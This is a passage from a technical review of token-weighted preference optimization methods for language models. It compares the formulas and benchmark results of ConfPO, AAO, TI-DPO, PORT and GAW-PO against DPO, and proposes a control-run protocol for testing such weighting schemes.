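On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the Arena-Hard win rate was 22.1% with no warm-up, 28.8% with the default 4% warm-up, 22.8% with 20% and 25.2% with 50%. DPO scored 23.2%. The win rates follow no smooth pattern as the warm-up changes, so some of the default's 5.6-point lead over DPO may be due to chance. Length-controlled AlpacaEval scores barely changed, and the run without a warm-up scored highest.

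The Llama-3-8B figures for DPO and TGDPO with PairRM are also identical to those in the TGDPO paper. If they were taken from that paper rather than from new runs, differences in evaluation could explain part of the gap.

### Confidence, shared words and influence on the last token

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, use the policy's own probabilities. Their method, ConfPO, modifies SimPO by averaging log-probabilities over only a subset $S$ of the tokens, those whose probability is below the average for their response:

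$$r(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Yoon and colleagues chose the tokens with below-average probability because they have the largest gradients, so ConfPO drops the tokens with the smallest. It also gives the remaining tokens more weight. If it keeps 40% of the tokens, each gets 2.5 times its coefficient under SimPO. However, ConfPO misses mistakes that the model is confident about. If the model wrongly writes "Tuesday" with a probability of 0.95 and the average is 0.85, ConfPO leaves "Tuesday" out of the loss. Yoon and colleagues report better results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard than with losses that use every token.

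Ambiguity Awareness Optimization (AAO) instead reduces the weight of words that the two responses share. Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, compare each token's input embedding, the vector that represents it before the model considers context, with the embeddings in the other response. The closest match gives a similarity $S_t$ between 0 and 1, and two thresholds turn it into a weight:

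$$a_t=\begin{cases}(1-S_t)^2 & \text{if } S_t \text{ is above the upper threshold}\\ 1+S_t & \text{if } S_t \text{ is below the lower threshold}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the weekday pair, "at noon." has exact matches and gets a weight of 0, which removes the leftover push on those words. But "Thursday" and "Tuesday" probably have similar embeddings, so AAO may also reduce the weight on the words that determine which response is better. Similarly, Dutulescu and colleagues point out that a wrong number counts as shared if the same digit appears anywhere in the chosen response.

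The published formula for $S_t$ rescales each token's similarities separately before taking the largest. Implemented as written, it would make every $S_t$ equal to 1 and every weight 0. The accompanying text describes rescaling over all pairs of tokens, which avoids this.

Li, Yin and colleagues report gains over DPO of up to 8.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.0 on Arena-Hard. A small network learns the thresholds with an extra loss that also raises the log-probability of the chosen response. Raising it amounts to supervised fine-tuning and may account for some of the gains.

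*Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (TI-DPO; Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to weight tokens. It takes the highest logit at the last step of a response, calculates how sensitive that logit is to each earlier token's embedding, and gives more weight to tokens with greater influence. Because the last token is often just a full stop, this method can give little weight to tokens that matter a great deal to the reader but don't affect the closing punctuation.

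The method mixes these scores with a bell curve centred on the middle of the response, which is meant to offset models' tendency to neglect the middle of a text. In an eight-token answer, the curve gives the fifth token 4.5 times the value of the first. This favours "Thursday" in "The meeting is on Thursday at noon.", where it is the fifth token, but would disfavour it in "Thursday at noon.", where it is the first.

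TI-DPO also adds a triplet loss, which pulls a third response, sampled from the policy, towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. TI-DPO averaged 62.3 across three base models and six benchmarks, and DPO averaged 57.7. In an ablation on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, replacing the weights with uniform ones lowered the average of six category scores from 60.7 to 56.6, and replacing them with random ones lowered it to 55.2. Removing the triplet loss lowered it to 58.3.

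### PORT and wrong labels

PORT, from November 2026, addresses a different problem: some labels are the wrong way round. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, derive weights that limit the damage from flipped labels. The ideal weight shrinks exponentially with the chance that the label is wrong times the size of the token's gradient. Since the first quantity is unknown and the second is expensive, PORT uses a substitute:

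$$a_t=\gamma\,\exp\bigl(-\rho\,(F^l_t-F^w_t)\bigr)$$

$F^w_t$ and $F^l_t$ are the percentile ranks, from 0 to 1, of the $t$-th chosen and rejected tokens' probabilities among all tokens in the batch. If the rejected token is much more probable than the chosen one, PORT lowers the weight because the label may be wrong. The substitute has a correlation of only 0.45 with the quantity it replaces.

This formula does not distinguish a wrong label from a wrong model prediction. If the model wrongly assigns high probability to the meeting being on Tuesday, PORT gives the correct label less weight where the model needs correcting. That may be worthwhile when many labels are wrong, but not when the data are clean.

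The settings also raise the total weight. With $\gamma$ at 1.5 and $\rho$ at 0.3, every weight lies between 1.11 and 2.02, so every token has a higher effective beta than under the DPO baseline. $\gamma$, which only multiplies beta, mattered more than $\rho$ in the search for settings. The experiments include no DPO run with beta raised to match.

With 30% of the labels flipped in AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following dataset, Llama-2-7B trained with PORT had a 67.6% win rate over its starting model, compared with 56.8% for DPO and 64.8% for SamS, which selects training examples. On Qwen3-4B, PORT and SamS had nearly equal win rates of 53.6% and 53.8%. Zhu, Wei and colleagues did not compare PORT with any other token-weighting method.

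The safety results are weaker evidence. After training on HH-RLHF with 30% of the labels flipped, the share of safe responses was 0.55 with PORT, 0.42 with DPO and 0.53 with SamS. These figures come from 100 prompts, so each has a standard error of about 0.05. A response can also be safe without being useful. In the paper's example, a user asks how to push a sister into a river, and the classifier counts the PORT model's rambling about Mother's Day as harmless.

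### Sparing rejected tokens that agree with the chosen response

GAW-PO (October 2026) weights rejected tokens by the effect of penalizing them instead of by their importance. Because of gradient entanglement, lowering the probability of a rejected token can also lower the probability of the chosen response. Dutulescu and colleagues estimate this side effect for each rejected token and weaken the penalty where it is large. Chosen tokens keep a weight of 1.

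Let $g^-_t$ be the gradient of a rejected token's log-probability and $g^+$ the gradient for the chosen response. A positive inner product means that penalising the token works against the chosen response. GAW-PO compares each token with its own pair's chosen response and with the average over the dataset, and keeps the larger result:

$$s_t=\max\bigl(\langle g^-_t,g^+_{\text{pair}}\rangle,\;\langle g^-_t,g^+_{\text{global}}\rangle\bigr),\qquad w_t=\sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

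Suppose a rejected response has three tokens with scores of 4, 0 and −2, all from the comparison with its own pair. Dividing the scores by 4 gives 1, 0 and −0.5, and the resulting weights are 0.27, 0.50 and 0.62. Under DPO, the scores are added without weights and total 2, so the three penalties together would work against the chosen response. Multiplying each score by its weight changes the total to −0.17, so the penalties slightly help the chosen response.

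The formula confines every weight to the range from 0.27 to 0.73, so even the most harmful token receives less than three quarters of its DPO penalty. The average weight is 0.489, so GAW-PO roughly halves the penalty on rejected responses as well as redistributing it among tokens. As with TIS-DPO, the gradients on a beginning shared by both responses no longer cancel. When beta is 0.1, a weight of 0.3 on the rejected copy leaves a net upward coefficient of 0.035 at the start of training.

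Calculating a gradient over all 7 billion parameters for every token would take too much computation. Dutulescu and colleagues instead attach a low-rank adapter to the model, a set of small matrices built from the largest components of each weight matrix, and measure gradients only there, without ever training the adapter. One backward pass gives the gradient direction for the chosen response, and two forward-mode passes give the inner products with that direction for all rejected tokens at once. They also rescale the chosen tokens' gradients so that a few surprising words don't dominate the direction.

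Computing the weights for the whole dataset took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for one training run. The weights depend only on the starting model and the data, so later runs can reuse them. Examples suggest that the weights respond to context. A marker that opens a code block got a high weight where the prompt forbade any extra text and a low one where it didn't. The word "acid" got a low weight where it was correct and a high one where it was wrong.

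### Eleven benchmarks and unequal learning rates

Dutulescu and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B on about 209,000 pairs with each method and tested it on 11 benchmarks with checkable answers, using three seeds. The table shows the overall averages, the scores on four of the benchmarks and the learning rates. BBH tests reasoning, and IPO is a variant of DPO that trains the margin towards a fixed target.

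| Method | Average of 11 | BBH | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval+ | GPQA | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.86 | 44.40 | 20.30 | 68.84 | 31.47 | – |
| DPO | 41.02 | 45.45 | 21.36 | 71.63 | 33.26 | 0.000002 |
| IPO | 40.66 | 45.37 | 20.72 | 71.12 | 31.99 | 0.000002 |
| KTO | 40.29 | 45.12 | 20.72 | 69.51 | 31.92 | 0.000001 |
| SimPO | 40.63 | 45.50 | 21.13 | 70.98 | 32.14 | 0.000002 |
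| TIS-DPO | 41.34 | 45.33 | 21.88 | 71.87 | 34.08 | 0.000002 |
| TI-DPO | 40.91 | 45.13 | 21.24 | 71.59 | 31.55 | 0.000005 |
| AAO | 40.52 | 44.87 | 20.92 | 71.32 | 30.88 | 0.000002 |
| GAW-PO | 41.99 | 49.81 | 24.78 | 73.52 | 29.76 | 0.00001 |

GAW-PO came first on 8 of the 11 benchmarks and beat DPO by 0.97 points on average. Nearly three quarters of that lead came from BBH and LiveCodeBench. GAW-PO scored below the untrained model on GPQA. The other three weighting methods were within half a point of DPO, and two of them scored below it.

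GAW-PO's 0.97-point lead is hard to interpret because its learning rate was five times as high as DPO's, so its model could change more in the one epoch that each was trained for. In a separate sweep over beta, Dutulescu and colleagues gave both methods the higher rate, and the two behaved similarly at the larger betas, including the 0.1 used in the table. Most of the lead may therefore come from the learning rate.

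The reported spread between seeds may also understate the real variation. Even the untrained model's scores vary across seeds, so at least part of the spread comes from sampling answers. The paper doesn't say whether the model was also retrained for each seed.

### What happens at a smaller beta

The beta sweep supports GAW-PO more strongly than the main table does. DPO peaked near a beta of 0.02 and collapsed at 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving as beta fell and averaged 47.82 at 0.002, better than DPO at any value in the sweep. Its score rose by 5.83 points from a beta of 0.1 to 0.002, six times its lead over DPO in the main comparison. A ranking of methods at a single default beta can easily reflect which method that default suits.

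To test whether the choice of tokens mattered, Dutulescu and colleagues trained two controls at a beta of 0.002, one that gave every rejected token the average weight of 0.489 and one that drew each weight at random between 0 and 1. The table also includes a variant of GAW-PO that replaces the dataset's average direction with two directions, each from a cluster of similar chosen responses.

| Weights on rejected tokens | Average of 11 | HumanEval+ | Average of the other 10 |
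|---|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.82 | 75.35 | 45.07 |
| GAW-PO with two clusters | 46.60 | 63.01 | 44.96 |
| Uniform | 45.73 | 62.40 | 44.07 |
| Random | 44.46 | 53.88 | 43.51 |

Uniform weights recovered most of the performance that DPO lost. Much of GAW-PO's stability at small betas therefore comes from penalising rejected responses less, regardless of which tokens get the penalty.

Choosing the tokens added another 2.09 points, but more than half of that gain comes from HumanEval+, a single programming benchmark. The two-cluster variant lost 12 points there and almost nothing elsewhere, although its weights also come from gradients. Scores on HumanEval+ are fragile at this beta, perhaps because of the answer format. Without that benchmark, GAW-PO's weights gained 1.00 point over uniform ones, and they made no clear difference on the mathematics benchmarks.

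The random control is slightly unfair. Its weights range from 0 to 1, more widely than GAW-PO's, so it tests the effect of more unequal weights as well as the effect of emphasizing the wrong tokens.

### When one method's developers run the others

Running every method on the same model, data and tests removes many differences that make published scores incomparable. But the developers of a new method know how to tune it, and they usually take the settings for competing methods from papers about other models. In this comparison, TI-DPO ran without its triplet loss, and AAO used fixed thresholds instead of learned ones.

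Several methods that beat a uniform loss in their own papers lost to DPO when a competing group ran them:

| Method | In its own paper | In a competing group's experiments |
|---|---|---|
| AAO | Up to 8.9 points above DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.0 on Arena-Hard | 0.50 below DPO (11 benchmarks) |
| TI-DPO | 4.6 above DPO (six benchmarks) | 0.11 below DPO (11 benchmarks) |
| ConfPO | Above SimPO and other uniform losses | 5.5 to 16.5 below DPO (sycophancy, three models) |
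| TIS-DPO | 22.3 above DPO (safe responses, Llama-2-7B) | 0.32 above DPO (11 benchmarks), 3.4 above DPO (six benchmarks) |

Lai, Lai and colleagues obtained the ConfPO result on their short therapy dialogues, where ConfPO also scored 7 to 12 points below SimPO, the loss it modifies. They attribute this gap to the fact that only about 60% of the low-confidence tokens overlapped with the sycophantic ones. Because the replies are so short, dropping tokens may also leave very few in the loss.

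These reversals show that a gain in a method's own paper is a poor predictor of its gain elsewhere. The original results could still be real, since AAO's gains came from judge models scoring open-ended chat and its later loss came from tests with right answers.

TIS-DPO beat DPO in experiments by two groups with rival methods, Dutulescu and colleagues and Yang, Lin and colleagues. Such results deserve more trust than scores researchers report for their own methods, since neither group had a reason to inflate a rival's score. However, the lead Dutulescu and colleagues found is small enough to be due to chance.

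### A protocol for testing token weights

To test whether a scheme finds the right tokens, train on the same pairs in four ways:

1. Ordinary DPO.
2. The weighted loss.
3. Uniform weights, with every chosen token at the scheme's average chosen weight and every rejected token at its average rejected weight.
4. Shuffled weights, with the scheme's own weights reassigned at random among the tokens of each response.

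The uniform run gives every token the average weight, so the total stays the same. Suppose a scheme gives the weekday a weight of 1 and the other seven tokens 0.2 each. The average is 0.3, so with beta at 0.1 the uniform run is DPO with a beta of 0.03. If it does as well as the weighted loss, any improvement over DPO at 0.1 comes from the lower beta.

The shuffled run also keeps the inequality among the weights and changes only which tokens get the large ones. For pairs with a shared beginning, both copies of the beginning need the same shuffle if the scheme gives them equal weights. Otherwise the copies no longer cancel, and the control differs from the original run in a second way. If a scheme updates its weights during training, as Se-DPO does, the shuffle has to be applied to the new weights after each update.

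*Commutator Memory* (2026) uses a similar control. The method reweights tokens selected by a score in DPO, and the control applies the same total change in weight to a random set of tokens. Over three seeds with 20 trials each, the confidence interval excluded zero in five of six comparisons on Qwen-3-4B.

Each of the four kinds of run needs its own search over beta, with the same range of values and the same learning rates. The search should use validation prompts that are not used in the final test. It matters most for plain DPO, which developers have the least reason to tune.

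The final comparison needs new seeds for both training and sampling. Assuming the benchmarks vary independently, the average over 11 benchmarks in Dutulescu and colleagues' results had a standard deviation of roughly 0.25 points between seeds. Detecting a one-point difference would take two or three seeds per method, but detecting TIS-DPO's 0.32-point lead four times out of five would take about ten. Variation between training runs would increase the number of seeds needed.

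The tests should include tasks with checkable answers as well as open-ended chat. The GAW-PO experiments have no chat benchmark, and the Se-DPO experiments rely entirely on judge models. Results on judged tasks should include average response lengths alongside length-controlled win rates. For tasks with checkable answers, reporting each benchmark separately helps readers see when one fragile test determines the average.

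Each of the four kinds of run needs five runs to test the values of beta and three more with fresh seeds at the best value, for a total of 32. At 40 GPU-hours each, that is 1,280 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model, and fewer with a smaller model or a sample of the pairs. Needing this much compute is a good reason to run the planted-error test first.
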